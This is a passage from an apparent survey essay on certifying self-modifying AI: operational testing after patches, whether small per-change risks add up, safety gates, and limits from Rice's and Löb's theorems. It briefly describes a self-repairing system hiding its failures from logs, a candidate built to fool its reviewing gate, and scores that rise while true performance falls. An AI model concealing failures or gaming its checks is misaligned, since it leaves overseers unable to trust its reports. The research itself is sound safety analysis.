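Prior confidence can also considerably reduce the testing needed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so the standard test requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicles are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, even under worst-case assumptions, but one who starts with 10% confidence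 needs 476 million.

These figures assume that each mile is independent of the others, although a vehicle might have had a long run of easy roads. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) showed that an assessor who allows for such dependence, and who starts with too little confidence, can eventually become less confident as failure-free tests accumulate. Salako and Muhammad found the same pattern in their 2026 study of driving monitors. Worst-case confidence rises at first, then falls, because a very long run without failures could reflect favourable conditions rather than good software. The decline starts later if the assessor has strong grounds for treating the tests as independent.

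### What survives a repair

All these results are about software that stays the same, and Salako and Muhammad say theirs apply only between significant updates unless the model allows for change. A system that repairs itself by restarting runs the same program again, and one that returns to a saved state runs a program that already has an operating record. But a patch or retraining creates a new program, with its own probability of perfection and no operating history.

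Littlewood and Strigini warned that the damage from a bad fix is unbounded. A one-line patch can remove a fault that causes a failure once a decade and introduce one that causes a failure every day. The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. They were writing about human programmers, and none of the research on changing software described here deals with AI that modifies itself, but the same difficulty applies when an AI writes the patch.

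The old record still has some value if there is reason to think the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much for a case in which version A of a vehicle has driven the 69 million miles without a death and its makers then replace it with version B. The number of further miles needed for 95% confidence in B depends heavily on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

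| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, B needs more miles than A did because A's assessor began with 90% confidence that A had met its engineering goal, while B's assessor has only a weaker belief that B is no worse than A. Driving A further cannot show that the update did no harm. Beyond a certain point, it even increases the miles B needs, because the better A looks, the more likely it is that B is worse.

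Evidence also loses value when a system stays the same but its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle tested in winter and then used in summer. Assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and additional winter driving helps less and less. They leave software updates to future work. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, combine the record from before a change with prior confidence that the software is free of faults. This helps most when there is little evidence from after the change.

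Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that, after a failure prompts a repair, it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the repair made no difference than to discard the record and start counting again. Salako and Muhammad give figures for a program that must have about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 requests. With a standard prior, it has to handle 4,602 requests without failure, or a total of 9,229 if one of them fails. With one set of more cautious assumptions, the figures are 46,861 and 52,320. This method ignores any improvement from the repair, but it also ignores the possibility that the repair made things worse.

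Good design can preserve more of the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini recommend small changes, simple interactions between parts and separate hardware for safety functions. A household robot could then rewrite its recipe planner without affecting the circuit that cuts the power when a motor overheats. But even an unchanged safety device's record may become less relevant. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate a safety monitor's effectiveness without considering the vehicle it monitors. The robot's new planner might create hazards that the old one never did, and the circuit might not detect them.

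### Changing faster than anyone can observe

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 requests a day and patches itself every night. Each new version has a 90% chance of being perfect, and a faulty one fails once in 10,000 requests, as in the earlier example. A faulty version then has a 90% chance of getting through a day without failing, so a day without failures raises the probability that the version is perfect only from 90% to 90.9%. That night the system replaces it with a new version, and the probability returns to 90%. If the system had stopped changing, the probability would have reached 96% after ten days without failures and 99.9995% after a hundred.

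The evidence that does accumulate is about the repairer. If one patch in ten introduced such a fault, the chance of a hundred days without failure would be only about 38%, so a clean hundred days suggests that the patches are better than that. This holds only if the system keeps making the same kinds of repair in the same way. Once it rewrites its repair mechanism, its earlier patches may provide little evidence about later ones. A clean record would also provide little evidence about very rare faults, because a fault that causes one failure in a billion requests would almost certainly not show up in any version.

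A system that repairs itself could also make its failure record unreliable. Ladkin's rule requires people to know about every failure, but the system might correct its mistakes without logging them. People who saw no failures in the record would then be too confident in the system.

Waiting longer between patches would give each version a longer record of use, but known faults would remain in the meantime. The system could also test each patch before using it. At a tenth of a second per test, 30,000 tests without a failure would take 50 minutes, so a nightly patch could be checked against a limit of one failure in 10,000 requests. Checking against a limit of one in a billion would take nine and a half years on a single machine. Both figures assume that the tests resemble real requests and that something can judge each answer as quickly as the system produces it, which is far from true for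 open-ended tasks.

Even if a self-repairing system changes every day, we can therefore have good evidence that it is moderately reliable, but not that it has the extreme reliability aircraft need. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s dealt with a similar limit for software that did not rewrite itself. Plant designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms if they needed greater reliability.

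## Whether small risks add up to certain failure

A limit of one failure in 10,000 demands still allows hundreds of failures if a system faces millions of demands. Similarly, even if each change an AI makes to itself is very unlikely to cause a disaster, it may make a great many changes, and Yampolskiy and Ellen both expect failure to become certain eventually. Whether it does depends on whether the risk per change falls quickly enough, and there is an exact threshold for this.

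### A product and a sum

Let δ_n be the chance that the nth change causes an unrecoverable failure, given that none of the earlier ones did. The chance of surviving the first N changes is

(1 - δ_1)(1 - δ_2) ... (1 - δ_N).

This product shrinks as N grows, but not necessarily to zero. As long as no single change is certain to be fatal, the product levels off above zero if the sum δ_1 + δ_2 + ... is finite, and goes to zero if the sum is infinite.

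Since 1 - δ is never more than exp(-δ), the product is at most exp(-(δ_1 + ... + δ_N)). If the sum of the risks is infinite, this bound goes to zero as N grows. If the sum is finite, the risks after some point add up to less than a half. The chance that any of them causes a failure is at most their sum, so the system has a better than even chance of surviving them all. Only finitely many changes come before that point, and the system has a positive chance of surviving those too.

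| Risk of the nth change | Survival after a million changes | After ten million | After a trillion | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 37% | 0.005% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/n | 87% | 85% | 75% | 0 |
| 0.01/n² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The first row is the familiar constant failure rate, counted per change instead of per hour. In the second row the risk keeps falling, but each doubling of the number of changes still adds about 0.007 to the sum, so the sum grows without limit and failure is eventually certain. The chance of survival falls to one half only after about 7 × 10^29 changes, which would take a system making a billion changes a second more than a thousand times the present age of the universe.

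In the third row, the first ten changes account for 94% of the total risk. A system that gets through them has a 99.9% chance of never failing. The exponent doesn't have to be 2, because the risks add up to a finite sum for any exponent above 1. With a risk of 0.01/n^1.1, the chance of never failing is still about 90%.

The argument that failure becomes certain if you wait long enough therefore holds for the first two rows but not the third. Knowing that a real system will go through many changes is not enough to tell which row it belongs in.

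### Whether the risk can fall fast enough

A good record alone does not show that a system will never fail. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has made n changes safely has about a 1/n chance of failing at the next one. These chances have an infinite sum, like those in the second row, so the observer needs some further reason to think the risk is falling faster than 1/n.

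One possible reason is that the system gets better at vetting its own changes. If the first change carries a 1% risk, and each change cuts the risk of the next by a tenth, the risks add up to no more than 10%, however many changes follow. But the improvement has to continue. If the risk stops falling at one in a billion per change, the first row applies again, though failure would probably take longer.

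Hardware noise need not set a floor of this kind, because a system can keep lowering the risk by adding copies and taking a majority vote. Suppose that each copy errs 1% of the time, independently of the others, and that something reliable counts the votes. To keep the risk at the nth change below 0.01/n², the system needs only 19 copies at the millionth change and 35 at the trillionth. Noise therefore prevents the risks from having a finite sum only if the system cannot keep adding copies, or if the copies fail together.

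New environments are a more serious obstacle, because they can bring back risks that had nearly vanished. A system might meet an unfamiliar environment after its 10th change, its 100th, its 1,000th and so on, with each one bringing a fresh 1% risk of failure. These encounters would become extremely rare, but their risks would still add up to infinity. The chance of survival would fall to a half after 69 of them. To avoid certain failure, the system would have to get better at coping with unfamiliar environments in general, so that each new one was less dangerous than the last.

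A flaw's rarity gives little protection against an attacker who is searching for it, even if random inputs would trigger it only once in 10^14 attempts. Attackers also improve, so the risk per change can stay level or rise even as the system gets better by its own tests.

Another condition gives a minimum chance of surviving for ever without fixing the risk of each step in advance. Let X measure a system's reserves on a scale from 0 to 1, where reaching 0 means permanent failure. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the expected value of X after the next step is at least its present value. Then the chance of never reaching 0 is also at least the present value of X. This is because X cannot exceed 1, so its average at any later time is at most the chance that it is still above 0. A system that starts at 0.9 therefore has at least a 90% chance of lasting for ever. This is more of a target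 than a method, because somebody still has to find a measure that behaves this way.

Over a finite life, an AI's chance of survival depends on the sum of the risks it faces. If it makes only a million changes, a constant risk of one in 100 million per change leaves a 99% chance of survival.

### A gate that learns from examples

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, applied the sum to safety gates, procedures that accept or reject each change a system proposes to make to itself. At step n, let f_n be the share of unsafe proposals that the gate would accept and s_n the share of safe ones. Scrivens requires two things:

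- The sum of all the f_n is finite, which limits the risk.
- The sum of all the s_n is infinite, so that the system never stops improving. Without this condition, a gate could pass by rejecting everything.

The main theorem is about gates that use a statistical classifier, which judges a proposal from some of its features. It assumes that safe and unsafe proposals overlap, so that any range of features found among safe proposals also turns up among unsafe ones. A stricter gate then inevitably turns away safe proposals along with unsafe ones. Scrivens shows that

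s_n ≤ C · f_n^β,

where β is less than 1 and C depends on the overlap. For two bell curves one standard deviation apart, β can be 2/3. If f_n falls as 1/n², s_n has to fall at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3), which also has a finite sum. The gate meets the first condition and fails the second. Similar reasoning works whenever f_n falls as a power of n greater than 1, provided that the overlap is substantial enough.

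Suppose that a classifier scores each proposal, and that the scores of safe and unsafe proposals follow bell curves, with safe proposals scoring one standard deviation higher on average. To accept only one unsafe proposal in a million, the gate's threshold has to be 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. That is 3.75 above the safe average, and only 87 in a million safe proposals score that high. Over a million steps, the classifier can therefore accept at most about 87 safe proposals. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a gate based on proof, assuming that such a gate accepts half of all safe proposals. More time hardly helps the classifier, since its ceiling was already 33 after 10,000 steps.

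Scrivens acknowledges an exception to the theorem. If f_n falls only slightly faster than 1/n, for example as 1/(n ln² n), its sum is finite but a classifier may still meet both conditions. The ceiling still applies, so the useful changes would continue but be very rare.

Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), tested 18 classifiers on a small neural network that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. Random changes to the network's 240 parameters left it safe only about 19% of the time. All 18 classifiers failed. One that Scrivens trained only once accepted 37% of unsafe changes on average, while another, retrained during the test, soon rejected every change. A deep network that had classified all its training examples correctly still accepted many unsafe changes it had not seen before. A few hundred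 steps cannot show whether an infinite sum is finite, but a system with false acceptance rates like these would soon accept unsafe changes.

### What the ceiling assumes

In one place Scrivens writes that the first condition makes a system "almost surely safe", which in mathematics means safe with probability one. A finite sum guarantees only a positive probability, as Scrivens correctly says in the introduction. In the example with 87 units, the f_n add up to 1, so if every proposal were unsafe, the chance of never accepting one would be 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires cutting the total to about 0.01, and the same formula then gives a ceiling of about two useful changes in a million steps. For classifiers with this much overlap, the correction makes the result even more pessimistic.

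The first condition is also too pessimistic, because it treats every proposal as unsafe. It is sufficient for a positive chance of safety but not necessary. The rate f_n applies only to unsafe proposals, so the risk at each step is f_n multiplied by the chance that the proposal is unsafe. In one of Scrivens's tests on artificial data, the best classifier accepted 18.5% of unsafe proposals and 86.4% of safe ones. It fails the first condition, because 18.5% at every step has an infinite sum. But if the system gets better at proposing changes, so that the chance of an unsafe one at step n is 0.01/n², the total risk is at most about 0.3%, and the classifier still accepts most safe changes indefinitely. Nobody has shown that an AI's proposals would improve so quickly.

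The ceiling also depends heavily on how well the classifier's evidence separates safe proposals from unsafe ones. The table shows results from Scrivens's formula for a million steps, with the f_n again adding up to 1.

| Distance between the safe and unsafe averages, in standard deviations | Most useful changes possible |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,950 |
| 4 | 226,000 |

In three simulated control tasks, Scrivens measured distances between 0.06 and 0.09, so 87 would be generous to a classifier there. Better evidence could move a gate down the table, though. The theorem assumes that the overlap stays the same, or at least never becomes arbitrarily small, so it may not apply to a gate whose evidence keeps improving. To accept half of all safe proposals while f_n falls as 0.01/n², the distance would have to reach 7.7 standard deviations by the millionth step and 10.6 by the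 trillionth. The required distance grows slowly, but it starts far above anything Scrivens measured.

### A gate that needs a safe place to start

Scrivens's proof-based gate begins with a version of the system that somebody has already shown to be safe. Suppose that the robot never comes closer to an obstacle than a margin m, and that changing the parameters by a distance d moves its path by at most L·d. Any version within a distance of

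r = m/L

of the original then misses every obstacle as well. The gate accepts a proposal if it lies inside this "ball" of parameters. If m and L are correct, it never accepts an unsafe one, at least on the routes for which somebody measured the margin. In Scrivens's terms, f_n is zero at every step.

Although the ball test relies on a proof, it is still a yes-or-no rule about the new parameters, as a classifier is. The theorem would rule it out too if safe and unsafe versions overlapped everywhere, but it does not because the ball contains no unsafe versions. A classifier that received the distance from the starting point as a feature could apply exactly the same rule. The two gates differ in whether they use prior knowledge of a safe region, and most of the difficulty lies in obtaining that knowledge.

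The region can also be tiny. For the robot, Scrivens found a radius of 0.0073, whereas the random changes given to the classifiers had a typical length of about 0.15, so practically all of them would have fallen outside the ball and been rejected. Scrivens tested the ball on changes about thirty times smaller, and the gate correctly accepted all 500. Since all 500 were safe, a gate that accepted every change would have done just as well.

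Half a million accepted changes inside one ball might also achieve very little, since they can never take the system further than r from where it began. In another test, 200 guided steps improved the robot's performance by about 3% and used up 95% of the radius. To go further, the system has to stop near the edge, establish a new margin and draw a new ball. When Scrivens tried this while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, the process had to be repeated 42 times in 200 steps.

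If every new ball has some independent chance of being wrong, the risks add up across balls, just as they did across individual changes. At the rate of the Qwen test, a million steps would need 210,000 new balls. To keep the total risk below 1%, each ball would have to be wrong less than about once in 21 million times. The sensitivities in that test were estimates, and Scrivens also found that a stricter safety check, with 50 prompts, caught 20 violations that a simpler one had missed.

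### The GPT-2 test

The theoretical paper includes one test on a language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Scrivens trained a small add-on with 147,456 parameters, after which the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 16.3. A version counted as safe if its perplexity stayed below twice that value, which left a margin of about 16.3. Scrivens estimated the sensitivity by trying changes in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five for caution.

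All 50 sampled changes inside the ball were safe, and 8 of 100 outside it were not. The gate accepted 35% of safe changes, which would give about 350,000 useful changes in a million steps instead of 500,000. These results are some evidence that the method can run on a real language model, but weak evidence about safety. With 50 safe samples, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of the changes inside the ball are unsafe. A model can also predict text very well and still give dangerous advice.

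Dividing the margin by the sensitivity estimate gives the ball a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the overall size of the add-on's parameters. The estimate therefore did not determine the ball's size either. Scrivens also derived a mathematical bound on the sensitivity of such models. If that bound replaces the estimate, the safe region for a network of GPT-2's size has room for only three or four training steps.

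### Changes proved from the same axioms

Treating risks as independent can be badly misleading if they share a cause. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI's method of changing itself is sound and never causes a disaster, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that makes each change fatal one time in a thousand. The first change then carries a risk of one in 10,000. If a million changes each carried that risk independently, the chance of surviving them all would be about 10^-43. The correct answer is 90%, because all the changes depend on the same uncertain fact. In the notation above, δ_n falls towards zero, since every change the system survives makes the flaw less likely.

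Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to use mathematical proof to link the risks in this way. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduced his research with Herreshoff on agents that approve building successors very like themselves, as tiles repeat a pattern. He argued that each change should carry no significant independent chance of catastrophic failure. Proofs are suitable because, if their axioms are true, so is every theorem that correctly follows from them, whether it is the first or the billionth.

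He had made a similar point in a 2005 mailing-list post, which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) quotes. He wrote that if a system of axioms is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. The later version sensibly requires more than consistency, because consistent axioms can still be false, for instance if one misdescribes the chip on which the AI runs.

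Let a be the chance that the shared axioms are wrong, and ε the independent risk that remains in each change. The chance of surviving N changes is then at least

(1 - a)(1 - ε)^N.

If a is 1% and ε is one in a trillion, the risk is at most about 1% for one change and 1.1% for a billion. Every added step creates more possibilities for error, as Yampolskiy warns, but here they add negligible risk. Testing could hardly establish so small an ε, because a single change would need about three trillion tests without a failure. Rushby and colleagues use a similar formula for software that may be perfect, with confidence in the program where this one has confidence in the axioms.

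The reply works only if ε is that small. If it is one in a billion, the guaranteed chance of surviving a billion changes drops from 99% to 36%. Anything that can go wrong independently at each change adds to ε, including a bit that flips while the system checks a proof or installs the new code. Mistakes in the proofs count too. MIRI mentions a digital signature scheme published in 2007 with a proof of security. The four-page proof contained an error, and other researchers broke the scheme two years later. Machine checking would catch most such errors, but a fault in the checker could let a bad proof through at any step.

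The axioms also have to stay true. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, points out that a proof about ideal transistors does not guarantee how real ones behave. An attack that flips bits in memory, for example, makes one axiom false for every change at once. In 2013 Yudkowsky limited his argument to certain changes that an AI makes within the highly predictable environment of a computer chip, at least in the early stages, and did not extend it to everything the AI might later do in the world.

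So the argument shows that a billion changes need not be much riskier than one, but not how to build a system for which this is true. Yudkowsky described the research as very far from how a realistic AI would work, and it did not settle how agents that reason with probabilities could approve their successors. Even purely logical agents have a problem when they share axioms, because a theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits how far a system can rely on proofs that use the same axioms as its own.

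## Whether a system can certify its own changes

Before a system changes itself, its gate must check whether the new version is acceptable. The gate is also a program, and often part of the system it protects, so two results in mathematical logic limit what it can do. Rice's theorem implies that no program can correctly determine the behaviour of every program, and Löb's theorem implies that a system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Neither theorem prevents a gate from being right about every change it accepts.

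### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so one such property is never outputting the command to delete the database. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which a computer can check by counting.

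The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the database property. For any program M and any input, they could write a new program that silently runs M on that input and outputs the delete command once M stops. The new program is safe exactly if M never stops, so checking it would determine whether M stops. Since no program can do this in every case, there is no perfect checker.

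The theorem rules out a method that judges every program correctly, but particular programs can still be easy to judge. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will not delete a database. Klein and colleagues proved much stronger properties of the seL4 kernel. A checker can be right about infinitely many programs, though it must err or give no answer on some others. Engineers can also choose to write programs that are easy to check.

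### A candidate that reacts to the verdict

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, applied this reasoning to self-modification. Their gate is a procedure that compares the current program with a proposed replacement and always halts with a verdict. A gate is sound if every change it accepts is an improvement, and complete if it accepts every improvement. They proved that no such gate can be both sound and complete.

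For the proof, they give a program a score of 1 if it eventually stops with the output 1 when its input is 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0, so any program that scores 1 is an improvement. For any gate, there is then a candidate q that works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on the question of whether to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

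The candidate, q, needs access to its own code, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has wrongly accepted a change that is no improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has wrongly rejected a real improvement.

The argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour, provided that one program can score higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted, an extreme version of an AI that has learned to predict its reviewer. They also wrote a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

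An easier task is to pick one improvement from a list of proposals that contains at least one. Moser and colleagues proved that no program can always do this either, even if it can read the code that generates the list. The list might contain a candidate that outputs 0 if the program picks it and 1 if it doesn't.

The theorem also rules out a gate that flips coins, always halts, and is wrong at most a third of the time on any proposal, even though q cannot predict such a gate's verdict. If this gate existed, an ordinary program could go through every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact chance of acceptance, and accept the proposal if that chance is at least a half. That program would never be wrong, which contradicts the theorem.

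Hiding the gate's code makes a bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that relies on a person's judgment, because that gate is no longer a program that is certain to halt, but people wouldn't necessarily judge any better.

### Guarantees within a time limit

A gate can be both sound and complete if the score counts only what happens within a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate receives a limited number of proposals. The gate can run each one for T steps and choose one that scores higher than the current program. It will then choose only improvements, and will always find one if the proposals include one.

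Here the gate correctly rejects the candidate q. The candidate would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

However, this guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues constructed a chain of changes in which every change raises the measured score while the true score falls. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but none within the time limit. Each change lets it solve one more task in time but makes it unable to solve another.

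| Changes accepted | Tasks solved in time (measured score) | Tasks solved too late | Tasks solved at all (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The gate measures its score correctly, and no candidate in this chain tries to fool it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss if the limit were long enough for the slow solutions to finish. Nobody knows how quickly the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

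Existing systems that rewrite themselves run a similar risk because they judge changes by measured scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, uses benchmark tests in place of the proofs that an older design required, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between such agents' scores on coding benchmarks and their potential to improve themselves further.

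Reusing a test also makes it less informative. If a million programs guess at random on 20 yes-or-no questions, about one of them will answer all 20 correctly. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) concludes that a better test result is not enough to certify a change unless the range of versions the system can reach stays limited relative to the available data.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter gate that accepts a change only if the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of wrong acceptances across the whole series of changes within a set limit. With a lower limit, the gate misses more improvements or needs more testing. The certificate also covers only the objective that the designers chose to measure.

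### What a sound gate gives up

A gate can easily be sound by rejecting every change, or complete by accepting every change, but neither gate is useful. A more useful sound gate accepts a change only with a valid proof that the change is an improvement. Checking a finished proof always takes finite time, and if the proof system proves only true statements, the gate never accepts a bad change. The theorem by Moser and colleagues therefore does not rule out a system that changes itself many times without ever making itself worse.

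Such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements. A program could list every change the gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs, but no program can list all true improvements. If q improves on p, then p never outputs 1. In some cases that is true only because p runs for ever, which no program can detect in general. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted changes would give a complete list, which is impossible.

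We can't tell from this argument how much a real system would lose, because the missed improvements might all be contrived programs that nobody would propose. But in a system that repairs itself, a missed improvement can be a missed repair. Suppose a fault crashes a program once a year, and an engineer has written a correct patch that nobody can prove correct. A sound gate rejects the patch, and the program keeps crashing. Since the gate only keeps out new faults, it can't guarantee freedom from malfunction unless the system had no serious faults to begin with.

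An AI that answers questions about programs faces a similar trade-off. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers an AI that may say "don't know" but never gives a wrong answer. The paper constructs a program that takes two inputs, another program and a record of the AI's reasoning about it. If the record is genuine and concludes that the other program always halts, the constructed program runs that program on the same two inputs and returns a different answer from the one it gets. Otherwise, the constructed program stops at once.

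If the AI is never wrong, the constructed program always halts, but the AI can never output that verdict. If it did, someone could give the constructed program its own code and the record of the verdict, and the program would have to return an answer different from the one it returns, which is impossible. Anyone who assumes the AI is never wrong can therefore prove that the program always halts, though the AI must leave that question unanswered.

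The people have an advantage only because they assume the AI is accurate. A second AI that made the same assumption could give the same proof. But if the first AI assumed its own accuracy and answered on that basis, its answer would be wrong.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a system with a proof-based gate is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines* and named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with a program that solves problems and one that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula that measures the machine's success.

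The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program at a stated time will bring higher expected utility than carrying on as before. When it finds one, the machine switches. The new program may replace any of the old software, including the searcher.

If the machine keeps its current code, it continues to search for other rewrites. A proof that switching is better therefore also shows that switching is better than waiting for another rewrite, so Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal". The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true, as in Yudkowsky's argument. Otherwise, the machine might prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

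Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and that in some artificial environments it could never prove any. But he considers Rice's theorem largely irrelevant in practice, since it concerns infinite domains and a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. The machine also only has to prove which of the two utilities is higher, not calculate them exactly. For example, he thinks it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the short time it takes to install the change.

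Proving that a faster search for rewrites would help the machine may be harder than it looks, because finding more rewrites helps only if they are good. The machine can prove that it will carry out only rewrites it has proved useful. To conclude that those rewrites will be useful, it also needs the premise that what it proves is true.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, provided that a program can list its axioms. Martin Löb published a stronger result in 1955. Let S be such a system and A any statement. Then S can prove

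"if S proves A, then A is true"

only if S can prove A itself.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose that S proves the sentence above, and add to S the axiom that A is false. The enlarged system can deduce that S does not prove A. This is equivalent to the enlarged system being consistent, because the new axiom leads to a contradiction exactly when S proves A. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that S proves A.

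Suppose an AI acts only when the formal system S proves that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can prove that the successor will take only actions that S proves safe. To approve the successor, it must also conclude that those actions will be safe, without knowing in advance what they are. By Löb's theorem, S can prove "if S proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that S can already prove safe. The AI would therefore have to check the successor's decisions one by one, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

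*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a milder case in which the AI builds an assistant that only proves theorems. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the AI cannot conclude that A is true until it has checked the proof line by line. Checking is usually quick once the proof exists, but nobody can check in advance the proofs that a successor will find ten years from now.

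Stronger axioms help only for a limited number of generations. An AI that uses a set of axioms S, plus the assumption that everything S proves is true, can approve a successor that uses S alone. But that successor has weaker axioms, and the one after it needs weaker ones still. An AI that starts with ten layers of such assumptions has used them up after ten generations.

Löb's theorem does not imply that the successor is unsafe, or that its safety cannot be proved. If the successor is simple enough, or something limits what it can do, the AI may be able to analyse the successor's behaviour directly, without assuming that whatever the successor proves is true.

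### Ways round Löb's theorem

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and all have at least a set level of reasoning power. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable.

Weaver's own method adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, one that has a perfect justification. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem because the system has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". The designers instead add a rule that whenever A would permit an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. The AI can then act on its assistant's report without checking the proof.

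Weaver proved that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. But the AI can no longer establish that its own theorems are true, so its designers have to judge that from outside.

For successors that act for themselves, Weaver also introduces an endless series of unspecified numbers, each exactly one larger than the next. Ordinary whole numbers cannot form such a series, because it would eventually fall below zero. But they can form any finite part of it, and a proof can use only finitely many axioms, so assuming the whole series causes no contradiction.

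Each agent then has to prove that its goal is assertible through many layers (assertible that it is assertible, and so on), and its number in the series sets how many. Trusting a successor adds one layer, and the two agents' numbers differ by one, so every agent can approve the next. The drawback is that no agent ever proves outright that it will reach the goal, and the number of layers has no definite value.

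*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead drops an assumption about self-knowledge used in the usual derivation of Löb's theorem, that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Without this assumption, the theorem no longer follows. This approach suits agents with uncertain beliefs about the world, but it is little help to a gate based on formal proof, because if S proves A, it can also prove that it does so by checking the steps.

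A simpler option is to limit what can change. Weaver suggests that the second agent might only prove theorems and leave all actions to the first, or that a self-modifying machine might be allowed to rewrite only certain parts of its code. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a LessWrong post about tiling agents research, would prefer to assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, under which the rest of the AI could still become very powerful. If the part that approves changes never changes, the system doesn't have to prove that a new approver is trustworthy, but it also can't repair that part.

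### Complexity and verification

Two papers from 2026 claim much wider limits on verifying safe AI. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) considers the record of a single interaction with an AI, which consists of an input, an output and the policy that the output should follow. The Kolmogorov complexity of this record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random bits have a complexity of about a million.

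Hasan proves that, for any sound proof system, once n is above some threshold, the system cannot prove that a particular record both follows the policy and has a complexity greater than n. Suppose it could do this for n = 1,000,000. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found one like this, and print the record. The program might need 10,000 bits for the search and another 20 to specify n. It would therefore describe the record in about 10,000 bits, which contradicts the proof that the record has no description of a million bits or fewer.

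Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all policy-compliant records above any given complexity. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem is about proving both that a record follows the policy and that its complexity is above a given level, and the obstacle is proving the complexity. A verifier only has to prove that the record follows the policy.

For example, suppose the policy forbids a car from choosing a speed above 50 kilometres per hour. A verifier can compare the chosen speed with 50, however many random details about the road the record contains. It certifies every compliant record without having to prove that any of them is complex.

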